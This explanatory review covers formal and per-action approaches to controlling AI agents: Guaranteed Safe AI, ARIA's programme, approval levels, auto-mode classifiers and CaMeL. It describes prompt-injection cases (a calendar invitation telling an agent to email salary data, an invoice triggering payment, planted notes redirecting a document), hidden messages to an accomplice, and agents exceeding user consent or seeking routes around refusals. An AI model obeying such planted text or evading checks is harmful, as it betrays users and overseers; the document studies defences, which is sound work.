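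Dalrymple and colleagues define a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee. A world model, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier together produce this guarantee. The verifier certifies that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and other people can check the certificate.

The world model has to predict what would happen if the AI produced a given output. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building one by how much safety each would provide if it worked. A simulator that is an uninspected neural network ranks near the bottom. Causal models that human experts have fully audited rank higher, and models proved to be faithful simplifications of the laws of physics rank higher still. The top option uses no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

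A world model does not have to predict everything. Nobody can model people both accurately and intelligibly, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour as nondeterministic. The world model lists everything a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and the verifier must show that the system is safe whichever of these the person does.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications in the same way. Specifications near the bottom rely on a panel of people to judge whether the system seems safe, or on another AI to interpret a rule written in English. Those in the middle are handwritten formal rules for limited properties, such as a robot staying out of a certain area, which engineers already write routinely. The top one is a complete encoding of everything people might want, which nobody expects to write soon. A specification that uses a measurable stand-in for harm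 is risky, because a system that optimises hard may satisfy the stand-in while doing harm. The specification also includes an acceptable level of risk, which they would ideally have society set through collective deliberation.

The verifier's certificate can have different strengths. The strongest is a proof that the system meets the specification for every input. A weaker one is a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation. The weakest is an estimate of that limit which approaches the correct value with more computation. All of these guarantees are relative to the world model.

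The verifier does not need to understand the neural network, because it can check the network's outputs one at a time. Moon and Varshney's proof about agent software also assumed nothing about the model, but it covered only which actions the software allows. A Guaranteed Safe AI proof is supposed to cover what those actions do to the world.

### A gatekeeper for a water tank

A gatekeeper sits between the AI and the equipment. It checks each action the AI proposes and hands control to a simpler, trusted controller if an action fails the check. The proof covers the combination of AI, gatekeeper and backup controller, so it holds however capable or unreliable the AI is.

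In an invented example, a water tank must always hold between 20 and 100 cubic metres. Every minute the AI chooses how much water to pump in, from 0 to 10 cubic metres. Customers draw between 2 and 6 cubic metres a minute, and the world model does not specify where in that range demand will fall. If L is the present level, u the inflow and d the demand, the level a minute later is L + u − d.

The backup controller turns the pump off when the tank holds more than 60 cubic metres and runs it at full power otherwise. Above 60, the level falls by 2 to 6 each minute, so it cannot pass 100 or drop below 54. At 60 or below, it rises by 4 to 8, so it cannot drop below 20 or pass 68. So once the level is within the limits, the backup controller can keep it there indefinitely.

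The backup controller needs a minute to take over, during which the pump keeps its last setting. So the gatekeeper has to ask where the tank could be after two minutes at the proposed inflow, one for the action itself and one for the handover. It approves u only if

L + 2(u − 2) ≤ 100 and L + 2(u − 6) ≥ 20.

Suppose the tank holds 88 cubic metres and the AI proposes an inflow of 9. In the worst case the level reaches 88 + 2 × 7 = 102, so the gatekeeper refuses and the backup controller takes over. If the AI proposes 7, the highest possible level is 88 + 2 × 5 = 98 and the lowest is 88 + 2 × 1 = 90, so the gatekeeper approves. A minute later it checks the next proposal. If that proposal fails, the tank still has room for the handover. By induction, the tank never overflows or runs low, whatever the AI proposes, even though the gatekeeper checks only two minutes ahead.

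The gatekeeper has to refuse some actions that would have done no harm. With demand at 5, for example, an inflow of 9 for two minutes would have raised the level only to 96. This matters little for a water tank, because the backup controller runs it perfectly well. Many jobs that people give to AI agents have no such fallback. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a review of 38 studies on verifying the plans of language-model agents, highlights one study of agents that carry out transactions, in which blocking most of the unsafe actions did not reliably lead the agents to finish their tasks safely. The review lists five goals for such verification, including soundness, scalability and preserving the agent's usefulness, and finds no method that achieves all five.

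The tank's guarantee also fails if the world model is wrong. A burst main could push demand above 6, or a closed valve could reduce it to zero. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If the chance of demand leaving its range is one in a million each minute, the tank is safe for a day (1,440 minutes) with probability at least 99.86 per cent. Over a year (525,600 minutes), this lower bound falls to 59 per cent.

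The bound is pessimistic, since demand outside the range will not always cause an overflow. It also shows why operators who check the world model against measurements and renew the guarantee each day have a much stronger guarantee than those who rely on one proof for a year.

A guarantee can also include probabilities inside the world model. If the world model gave some small probability to very high demand, the verifier might prove that the chance of a violation is at most 0.01 per cent a day. The operators would then have to add the 0.14 per cent chance that the world model itself is wrong, which they have to estimate from experience.

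### Why only proof might hold against a more capable system

Tegmark and Omohundro go further than Dalrymple and colleagues, arguing that provably safe systems are the only way to be sure of controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything.

The proposal starts from the prediction that AI will surpass the best human hackers and that some of it will be hostile. Training one model to behave well does not protect against another model that someone has trained to attack, or a freely available model that a criminal has altered. Power grids, laboratories and data centres must therefore withstand any AI, including one designed to do harm.

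Tegmark and Omohundro then claim that if no proof of a system's safety exists, a hostile AGI will very probably find and exploit a flaw. This premise makes proof look like the only option, but it is too strong, because a system can be safe although nobody has proved it. Gödel's completeness theorem says that whatever follows from a set of axioms has a proof from them, but somebody first has to write axioms that describe the system, and for most real systems nobody has. It is much easier to accept the weaker premise that, without a proof, people cannot be sure a far more capable attacker will find no flaw. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves distinguish a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people have very good reason to believe it is.

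Their next premise is that no intelligence, however great, can prove a false theorem or do what is provably impossible. This is true, and it is the argument's main attraction, because other safeguards can all weaken as the attacker gets cleverer. If a controller can only choose a number between 0 and 10, even a superintelligent one cannot overflow the water tank, provided the world model is right. But "impossible" means impossible within the world model. If the controller could also send messages to the staff, it might persuade someone to open a valve by hand, which the equations for the tank don't account for.

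Tegmark and Omohundro also rely on the fact that proofs are much easier to check than to find. The proof checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is about 300 lines of Python. People could therefore let an AI they do not trust design a program and prove it safe, then check the proof on hardware they do trust. Claude's software proofs have since supported this premise. An untrustworthy AI might still pass a hidden message to an accomplice through its choice among several correct designs. One defence is to require a proof that the answer is the only correct one, so that the AI can only give that answer or none.

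The proposal then depends on the claim that people can model "physical, digital, and social systems" precisely enough to say which actions to forbid. In its main illustration, a terrorist group uses AI to design and release a virus. Provable safeguards are meant to stop the group at every stage. The AI would not produce a design without a proof that the design was harmless to people, and DNA synthesis machines and drones would not operate without proofs of safety. Each safeguard requires a formal definition of harm and a world model that connects the action to that harm.

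Finally, the plan needs nearly everyone to take part. Tegmark and Omohundro call for global standards requiring all sufficiently powerful hardware to block unproved code. A country or company that ignored the standards could still build a dangerous AI, although verified infrastructure elsewhere would be harder for that AI to attack.

They also expect that the powerful systems people eventually deploy will mostly not be neural networks, because networks are too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would rewrite these as ordinary code with proofs. Hatfield-Dodds replies that explicit software will not match machine learning at what it does best, so people will keep using neural networks for those tasks and will still face the risks. Hatfield-Dodds also argues that building AI that only answers questions does not help much, because anyone can put it in a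 loop that asks what to do next and carries out the answer.

### Whether anyone can write the world model

Critics of Guaranteed Safe AI mostly accept that the logic is valid but doubt that the world model can be good enough. Hatfield-Dodds says the proposal only moves the problem from convincing people that the AI is safe to convincing them that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort directly on working out what could go wrong and why it would or would not.

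DNA synthesis shows how difficult the proposal would be to carry out. Proving a sequence harmless requires a world model of what it would do in a human body. Hatfield-Dodds estimates that building one would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since biologists do not yet know what much of the RNA in the human body does. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes in the life of an unusually simple cell, which was then a notable achievement. A human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells, and some diseases take years to develop.

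Perfect equations would not be enough either, because a prediction also depends on the starting state. To predict what a virus will do to a particular person, a world model needs data on the state of that person's body. A detailed map of about one-millionth of a human brain, published in 2024, took up 1.4 million gigabytes.

Proofs about physical outcomes also have little precedent. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. They ruled out certain bugs but did not prove that the rover would land safely. Makers of self-driving cars have strong commercial reasons to want a proof that their cars will not crash, but none has one. Proofs about approximate world models can still make such cars safer.

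Defenders of the proposal answer that a world model can be reliable without being precise. The water tank's world model gives only a range for demand, between 2 and 6, but this is enough to prove that the tank never overflows. Such a model is conservative, meaning that it allows for everything that can happen and much that never will. It may not need a precise starting point either, because it can begin from a range of possible states.

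They also suggest a conservative approach to viruses. A verifier could compare each protein of the virus with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair would let the virus enter a cell. This is a much smaller task than simulating a whole body, but it would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies. It also would not prove that the DNA is harmless, because a sequence might do harm in other ways, such as by producing a poison. The world model would need to cover every such route.

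The defenders also limit the proposal to electricity grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well and that do not depend heavily on what any one person does. They do not offer it for chatbots, because nobody can formally specify what makes a conversation safe. Critics see a tension because advocates cite the dangers of very capable general AI to show that the work is important, but cite narrow systems to show that it is feasible. The defenders reply that many narrow applications could together cover a great deal, and that protecting critical infrastructure would reduce the damage a hostile AI could do.

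Because world models may become unreliable over time, the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal recommends guarantees that cover short periods, with constant monitoring, as in the water tank example. This works where a safe fallback exists, such as a conservative operating plan for an electricity grid. It does not help once an AI has published a dangerous design, because the design cannot be withdrawn.

Dalrymple and colleagues make two more general replies. The first is that every method of making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit, so others can criticise them. This is a real advantage over testing, which relies on the often unstated assumption that the future will resemble the tests. The second is that an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so good enough world models must be possible. This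 does not quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict the results of only one plan that works, while the defenders' world model has to cover every plan the attacker might try. The attacker's knowledge may also be stored in a neural network in a form that no person can audit.

The critics seem to be right about chatbots, viruses and anything else that depends on the details of human bodies or minds, but the defenders seem to be right that engineers can prove useful things about physical systems with known limits and a safe fallback. How much of the economy consists of such systems is an empirical question, and a British government programme set out to answer part of it.

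### ARIA's change of plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that runs from mid-2024 until the end of 2027. It began under David Dalrymple, the first author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper. The original plan had three technical areas. The first would build the mathematical languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. The second would train AI systems to use those tools, and the third would apply the results to problems such as running energy networks and designing clinical trials.

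ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation for the machine-learning work. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency funded up to five teams for three and a half months to write full proposals. It then stopped the competition shortly before applications closed.

Dalrymple explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November. Each new frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. Dalrymple therefore expected ordinary commercial models to soon have many of the abilities the programme needed, which made a specialised team seem much less valuable. Dalrymple mentioned to colleagues that ARIA would more likely than not select none of the applicants, and the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?"

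Nora Ammann, who worked with Dalrymple on the programme, later became its director. In May 2026, she set out the programme's second thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, giving two reasons for the new direction. The first is the speed of AI progress, which led ARIA to cancel the machine-learning area and move its £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, into the mathematical tools. The second is political. The original thesis expressed the hope of building a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verifiable gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely international agreement on this less likely, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead.

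The progress of commercial models helps the technical side of Guaranteed Safe AI, since it makes proofs easier to produce and may make world models easier to write. But the loss of hope for an international consensus is a problem for any plan that, like Tegmark and Omohundro's, needs nearly everyone to adopt it. Neither reason shows that researchers tried to build adequate world models and failed.

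The programme has nevertheless moved its initial focus to cybersecurity, where world models are unusually easy to write. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. A firewall handles streams of data, which a formal specification can describe exactly. Dalrymple explained the move by saying that results come faster in information technology and that society may have less time to prepare than the programme first assumed. Ammann adds that AI's growing skill at attacking computers makes the work more urgent.

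ARIA now funds teams that work in eight-week cycles to build security software with machine-checked proofs. A separate team attacks each verified system. This is sensible because an attacker can look for whatever the proof's assumptions left out.

Physical systems remain in the plan for later. Ammann describes a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller whose combined behaviour is certified, the same structure as the water tank's. The thesis also treats several of the critics' concerns as open research problems. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, so ARIA is funding better ways to write and audit them. Another open problem is how a regulator could know that a proof concerns the machine actually in use. The programme assumes that AI agents can speed up this work without being trusted blindly, but how much they can help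 depends on how aligned and reliable they are. Ammann therefore treats it as an open question whether frontier models will stay reasonably steerable through 2030.

Others in the field have turned in the same direction. A newsletter about progress in Guaranteed Safe AI changed its focus to security in late 2025 (*Can we secure AI with formal methods*, 2025). *AI Security Priorities* ranks the formal verification of security properties ninth in importance, partly because AI agents may act in ways that people cannot fully monitor and may try to exploit weaknesses in the systems that run them. In June 2026 Irving and colleagues published a survey of formal-methods experts. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), it asked whether formal methods could do much to secure the infrastructure AI runs on.

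## Approving an AI agent's actions one at a time

Even when nobody can write an adequate world model, a company can approve or reject each action as its agent proposes it. It can base the decision on written rules, or leave it to another AI system or a person.

### One request from start to finish

Surapani and colleagues trace authority through five parties. A user has a task. A company, called the operator, chooses the agent's tools and supplies its credentials. A main agent plans the work and may hand parts of it to sub-agents. The tools, such as a calendar or a payment service, carry out the actions. Authority should shrink at every handover, so a sub-agent asked to summarise a document cannot also edit it.

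In one example, a user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings. The system turns this request into a scope, a list of what the agent may do for this task, which here is only to read one week of the calendar. For other tasks, the scope might also specify permitted recipients, an expiry time and whether the agent may delegate further. Turning requests into scopes is difficult to automate because ordinary credentials can express permissions such as "read files" but not the purpose of the task.

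The assistant then requests the week's calendar entries. At the enforcement point, a policy engine (software that compares requests with written rules; some engines have proofs about their own behaviour) checks who is making the request, on whose behalf, for what operation, and whether the permission is still valid. The permission covers reading the calendar, so the request goes through.

One of the invitations contains an instruction to email salary information to an outside address. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so the assistant may treat this instruction as part of its job. The system has labelled everything from the calendar as untrusted. When the assistant tries to look up the salary, the policy engine blocks the request because personnel records are outside the scope and the request stems from untrusted text. It blocks the email for the same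 reasons.

Neither refusal depends on recognising the sentence as an attack. A filter for malicious wording would have to cover every phrasing of the request, whereas the scope only has to exclude personnel records and email.

When a rule blocks an action, the system logs the action, the content that prompted it, the rule, the user's instruction, the chain of delegation and the scope. Each log entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so an entry that has been altered no longer matches the fingerprint stored in the next. The user can then confirm the refusal, approve the action once or narrow the request.

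Many organisations are far from this standard. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata, in which only 28 per cent of organisations could trace their agents' actions to a responsible human across all their systems.

### The confused deputy

The planted invitation exploits the confused deputy problem, which Norm Hardy described in 1988. Hardy's deputy was a compiler on a shared computer. It had permission to write to a directory that also held the billing records, and users could tell it where to put its debugging output. When a user gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to determine which of its permissions to use for which request.

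AI agents are especially prone to this problem because an attacker doesn't need to be one of their users. Surapani and colleagues describe a user asking an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message asks for a payment, and the main agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that the task was only to read. The sub-agent then sends the payment service a valid credential. The service can verify the caller's identity, but it has no way to detect that the instruction came from a stranger's email.

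The remedy is to attach authority to the task instead of to the agent. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday. The sub-agent that pays should receive authority to buy that flight for at most $1,500, so it could pay an $847 fare but make no other purchase. Surapani and colleagues found no standard way to pass such limited authority from the user to the payment service. In Amazon's Bedrock Agents, for example, an agent calls another agent using permissions that the company granted to its role, and these are not narrowed to the user's request.

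How well a check works also depends on where it is enforced. A check close to the model has access to the user's request and the suspicious invitation, but a sub-agent that contacts the email service directly may bypass it. A check inside the email service is much harder to bypass, but it receives only a valid credential and an outside address, so it would have to block all outside email or let this message through. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several enforcement points, since no single one both has information about the whole task and controls the final action.

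### Four levels of approval for a server

*Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (He and Yu, 2026) presents a detailed design based on Sienicki and Sienicki's principle that actions with greater potential consequences need stronger authorisation. Its main example is an agent that maintains servers and has to fix a service that has slowed down.

| Proposed action | Level | Required before it happens |
|---|---|---|
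| Restart a program that stores no data | 2 | Written rules permit it |
| Return to an earlier version of the software | 3 | Automated validators also examine the evidence and vote |
| Change the firewall | 4 | Validators approve, and human operators sign |
| Delete a database or the audit logs | 5 | Nothing suffices; the agent may never do it |

At level 0 an agent can only look things up, and at level 1 it drafts a change for a person to submit. The agent holds no server credentials at any level. Only a separate program, the broker, can make changes.

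Suppose the agent wants to open a port in the firewall to get traffic moving again. The system first turns the proposal into a precise contract that names the firewall, the port and the way to reverse the change. It attaches evidence, such as measurements of the slowdown and the incident ticket number, and then scores the consequences. In He and Yu's example, the score is 8.5, which puts the change at level 4.

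The validators, which are automated reviewers without credentials of their own, now vote. One specialises in security and can veto the change, as it would if the agent tried to open remote login to the whole internet. If the change passes, human operators sign that exact contract and its evidence. The system then issues a certificate, which the broker checks before changing the firewall.

The score is a weighted sum of five factors: how much the action affects, how far it expands anyone's privileges, how sensitive the data is, how hard the action is to reverse, and how uncertain the evidence is. The sum can be low even when one factor is severe. If each factor runs from 0 to 10 and all have equal weight, deleting a small database might score 1, 0, 2, 10 and 1, an average of 2.8, while a firewall change might score 7, 6, 4, 2 and 5, an average of 4.8. The deletion gets the lower score although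 nobody can undo it. To prevent this, He and Yu let written policy set a minimum level for a type of action, whatever its score.

In five runs over 500 proposed changes that three engineers had labelled, a prototype chose the same approval route as the engineers in 96.8 per cent of cases. It sent 68.2 per cent fewer actions to people than a system in which people approve everything. Its rate of unsafe admissions was 0.4 per cent, or about four a day for a company whose agents made 1,000 changes daily. The tests ran on a single workstation with simulated servers, and they measured only the routing, not how often the human signers would catch a bad change.

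### Withdrawing permission midway

An approval can become wrong before anyone acts on it. Suppose two operators sign the firewall change at 10:00, and a minute later a monitor detects an intruder on the network. In He and Yu's design, every certificate carries the revocation number in force when the system issued it, say 1. The intrusion alarm raises the current number to 2. The broker compares the two numbers and refuses to make the change because the certificate is out of date.

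The broker also compares the server's current state with the evidence behind the approval. If a colleague has altered the same firewall in the meantime, the broker stops, because the operators signed for conditions that no longer hold. If it cannot obtain the latest revocation number, perhaps because the network is down, it refuses every change at levels 3 and 4. In the prototype, a new revocation number reached the brokers within 12.4 milliseconds in 95 per cent of cases.

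Revocation cannot undo a change that the broker has already made. It also works poorly with the credentials that most companies use, which expire at a set time whether or not the task is still going on. A user might cancel the Tokyo trip while the sub-agent's payment credential still has ten minutes left. When part of the work has gone to another company's agent, Surapani and colleagues see no established way for the cancellation to reach it. They also warn that people who are asked to renew their approval too often respond by choosing "remember my approval".

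### How carefully people approve

A signature protects the firewall only if the signer would have refused a bad change. Much of the best evidence on this comes from coding agents, whose users may approve hundreds of actions in a day. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask by default before it changed a file or ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 per cent.

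A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are harmless. Users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented for approval, so they do object to some things. But they may reject a plan just because they prefer another approach, so comparing approval rates for commands and plans doesn't measure carelessness either.

To measure how often people refuse dangerous commands, a study has to show them some. Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would never run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50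 or more prompts.

The testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them, so they may have been less careful than with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that its alternative was better. But one would expect the same decline over a session in real work, because someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless, and reading it closely takes time.

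People can also defer to automated advice on tasks in their own speciality. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions for 12 of the images were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. The accuracy of the very experienced radiologists fell less, from 82 to 46 per cent.

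Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without a close look. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 per cent still often approved at least one type of action without close review. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code for a reviewer to find. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions without close review, perhaps because heavy users hear about more incidents and face more prompts. The survey cannot confirm this explanation, and it relies on developers' reports of their own behaviour.

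Anthropic found that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point switched off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these the user had set the agent to run without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt gave too little information to judge the action.

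### Replacing the approver with a classifier

Anthropic responded by taking most of these decisions away from users. In auto mode, which became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026, a classifier decides whether each risky action may go ahead. The classifier, itself a language model, receives only the user's messages and the actions themselves. It does not receive Claude's explanations, so they cannot influence its decision, or the files and web pages that Claude has read, where an attacker might have planted instructions.

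In the study with paid testers, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89 per cent), including 800 that the testers approved. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both checks would have stopped 943, barely more than the classifier alone. If the testers had caught the classifier's 116 misses at the same rate as dangerous commands overall, they would have caught about 16, so the two checks seem to have tended to miss the same commands.

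The classifier did less well on real cases. Anthropic collected 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and an early version of the classifier let about nine of them (17 per cent) through. It usually recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented, which is what the approver is there to decide. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) does not authorise Claude to overwrite the project's history.

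Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of flagged sessions in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the controlled study, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. A further limitation is that another AI model graded the harm.

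OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test whether instructions hidden in web pages and other content could make agents do harm, as in the confused deputy problem. With GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, 19 per cent of attacks succeeded when the agent had full access and 5.8 per cent under Auto-review. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only about one in a thousand succeeded without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence about the effect of Anthropic's classifier.

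Both products keep people involved in important decisions. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and describes auto mode as a poor substitute for careful human review of those changes. The classifier is better than what most users were actually doing, which was much less careful.

### What makes a review substantive

*LAAF*'s distinction between ceremonial and substantive review helps explain why a careful reviewer might still be useful when the average one is not. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) say that overseers can intervene effectively only if they understand when to act and have the power to do so. An overseer with responsibility but no power gives the organisation only an illusion of control. Manheim and Homewood describe systems that include a person merely to tick a box and give that person no real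 way to disagree.

A signature doesn't show whether the reviewer checked carefully, so an organisation has to test its reviewers. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) suggests measuring how long reviews take, how often reviewers overrule the system and how many deliberately planted errors they catch. Acme could add 20 forged invoices to a month's real ones and count how many Jane stops before any money is paid. Her overall approval rate would be much less informative, because a rate of 97 per cent could mean either that the agent is very good or that Jane is very inattentive.

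Reviewers also need enough information to judge an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares the approval prompts of many products and finds that most show only the raw command on a single line. The command "python3 setup.py", an example from *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, looks routine, but it runs whatever instructions the file setup.py contains, so reviewers can't judge it without knowing what is in the file.

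Surapani and colleagues would show the approver the proposed operation and its target, the details of the request, the kinds of data involved, the scope of the task and the sources that influenced the agent. For the salary email, the most useful of these facts is the source, because the approver would see that the idea came from a calendar invitation. The approver should also be able to narrow the request or edit its details, since people who can only accept or refuse may accept too much to get their work done. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, adds that prompts could show whether an action is recoverable.

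Better approval prompts take longer to read, so they suit a few important decisions better than hundreds of small ones. Kasneci and Kasneci propose minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions, to reserve enough time for each. He and Yu give approvers a structured contract and the evidence for it, but still expect some of them to sign negligent changes under pressure.

### The case for approving actions individually

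This approach doesn't require a theory of how the model works. The policy engine in the calendar example would have blocked the salary lookup whether the assistant had been deceived, had made a mistake or was pursuing its own aim. A company can therefore replace its model without rewriting the rule. Replacing written rules with a classifier removes some of this advantage, because the company then has to know how reliable a second model is. But the classifier is easier to test than the agent because its job is much narrower.

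People can also change a permission quickly. If Acme learns of a new kind of invoice fraud, it can lower the $25,000 threshold the same afternoon, while a Guaranteed Safe AI system might need a new world model and a new proof. But people can loosen limits just as easily. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written standing rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. The share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

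The third advantage is that approvals leave a record. After an incident, investigators can find out who delegated the task, which rule applied and what evidence the approver had. People who believe that an agent acted wrongly can also use the record to challenge the decision. Surapani and colleagues point out that the record has a limit that cryptography can't remove. A digital signature can show that someone used Jane's key to approve a payment, but not that Jane understood what the payment was for.

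### Fatigue, delay and harmful sequences

The evidence on fatigue is a strong argument against asking people to approve every action, but a weaker one against asking them to approve a few. He and Yu's levels and Anthropic's classifier both cut the number of decisions that reach a person. Making actions reversible can also reduce the need for approval. Claude Code's auto mode skips the classifier when Claude edits files inside a project, because developers can inspect and undo those edits later. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

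A person can also approve a plan instead of its individual steps. People seem to examine plans more closely, but the agent may depart from the plan, or a step may do more than its description suggested. A company would still need an enforcement point to check each step against the approved plan.

Delay can also cause harm. If a hospital's booking system fails at three in the morning, waiting for two signatures on a firewall change may be worse than risking a bad change. He and Yu would handle emergencies with narrow, short-lived permissions and a compulsory review afterwards. They warn against bypassing the authorisation system, because that loses the evidence and the record. They concede that people may abuse emergency access. Manheim and Homewood say that limits set in advance may be the only workable way to control actions that happen too fast for anyone to judge.

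The hardest objection is that an agent can do harm through a sequence of steps that are each permissible. An agent may have permission to read a confidential file and to send email, but nobody intended it to email the file to a stranger. In He and Yu's server example, opening a firewall, widening an account's access, restoring old software and exporting logs might each pass review, but together they could expose the company's data.

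A cumulative limit, such as the monthly cap in *Provable Compliance*, works for harms that add up, as spending does. Information is much harder to add up. An assistant that can read someone's calendar, location, email and contacts might work out a relationship that none of these sources reveals on its own. Surapani and colleagues examined ten families of security mechanism and found that each at best partly limits what an agent can learn or disclose by combining permitted steps.

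One partial answer is to track where information has been. A rule might require an agent that has read a confidential file to get fresh approval before sending anything outside the company. This would stop the leak, but it would also require approval for a harmless meeting request, which brings back the problem of too many prompts.

Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* noticed that an agent may also look for another way to reach a goal after a refusal. This is useful if the agent finds a safer method, but it bypasses the refusal if the person objected to the goal itself. Claude Code returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. That rule can catch an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions, but not a harmful sequence in which every step is permitted.

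## A proved check around an unproved model: CaMeL and Cedar

The policy engines and brokers that check an agent's actions are tiny compared with the language model they restrain. Engineers can hope to prove a small program correct, so a company could prove that the check works and let people decide what it should permit. Control engineers have divided the work similarly for decades.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

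In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture for machines whose best control software was too complicated to verify. The complicated controller normally runs the machine. A monitor switches to a much simpler, verified controller before the machine reaches a state in which the simpler one could no longer keep it safe. Sha later cited the Boeing 777, which had a sophisticated new flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. Engineers now call this approach runtime assurance.

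Suppose a neural network drives a delivery vehicle with a top speed of 10 metres per second. The brakes slow the vehicle by 5 metres per second every second, so it needs 10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres to stop. If a monitor measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, the vehicle can travel another metre between checks, so the monitor must brake whenever an obstacle is within 11 metres. A proof that the vehicle never hits a stationary obstacle requires facts about the speed, the brakes and the distance sensor, but none about the neural network. The gatekeeper in Guaranteed Safe AI applies the same idea with a more ambitious world model.

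Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, argue that developers should build systems this way instead of trying to align their models. Training suppresses many of a language model's faults but leaves a huge number that are each rare. Bloomfield and Rushby would therefore treat the model as an untrusted black box and rely on external monitors, partitions between components and fail-safe mechanisms.

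They concede that a guard may itself need AI, since perception is difficult to build without it. In that case, they want the guard to differ from the system it monitors and to be demonstrably more reliable. They also accept that for general-purpose agents, which write software or handle correspondence, it is hard to specify a correct result or check for one.

A further problem is that software agents often have nothing equivalent to brakes. The usual fallback is to refuse the action, which is safe only where doing nothing is safe, and which leaves the user's task unfinished.

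### How CaMeL handles a request

CaMeL applies this approach to prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read, as in the malicious calendar invitation. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper. CaMeL builds on a 2023 proposal by the software developer Simon Willison to split an agent into two language models, one that plans and one that reads.

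*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) describes the CaMeL paper's main example. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that the meeting notes contain Bob's address and the document's name.

The planning model receives this request but never the notes. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, which finds the notes, extracts the name and the address, fetches the document and sends it. A quarantined model then reads the notes. It cannot use any tools and can only return the value the program specifies, such as an email address. If someone has planted an instruction in the notes to delete all the user's files, it has no effect, because the program has no step that deletes files.

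Willison's original design stopped there. Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out that a planted sentence could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The program would then follow its plan exactly and send the document to the attacker.

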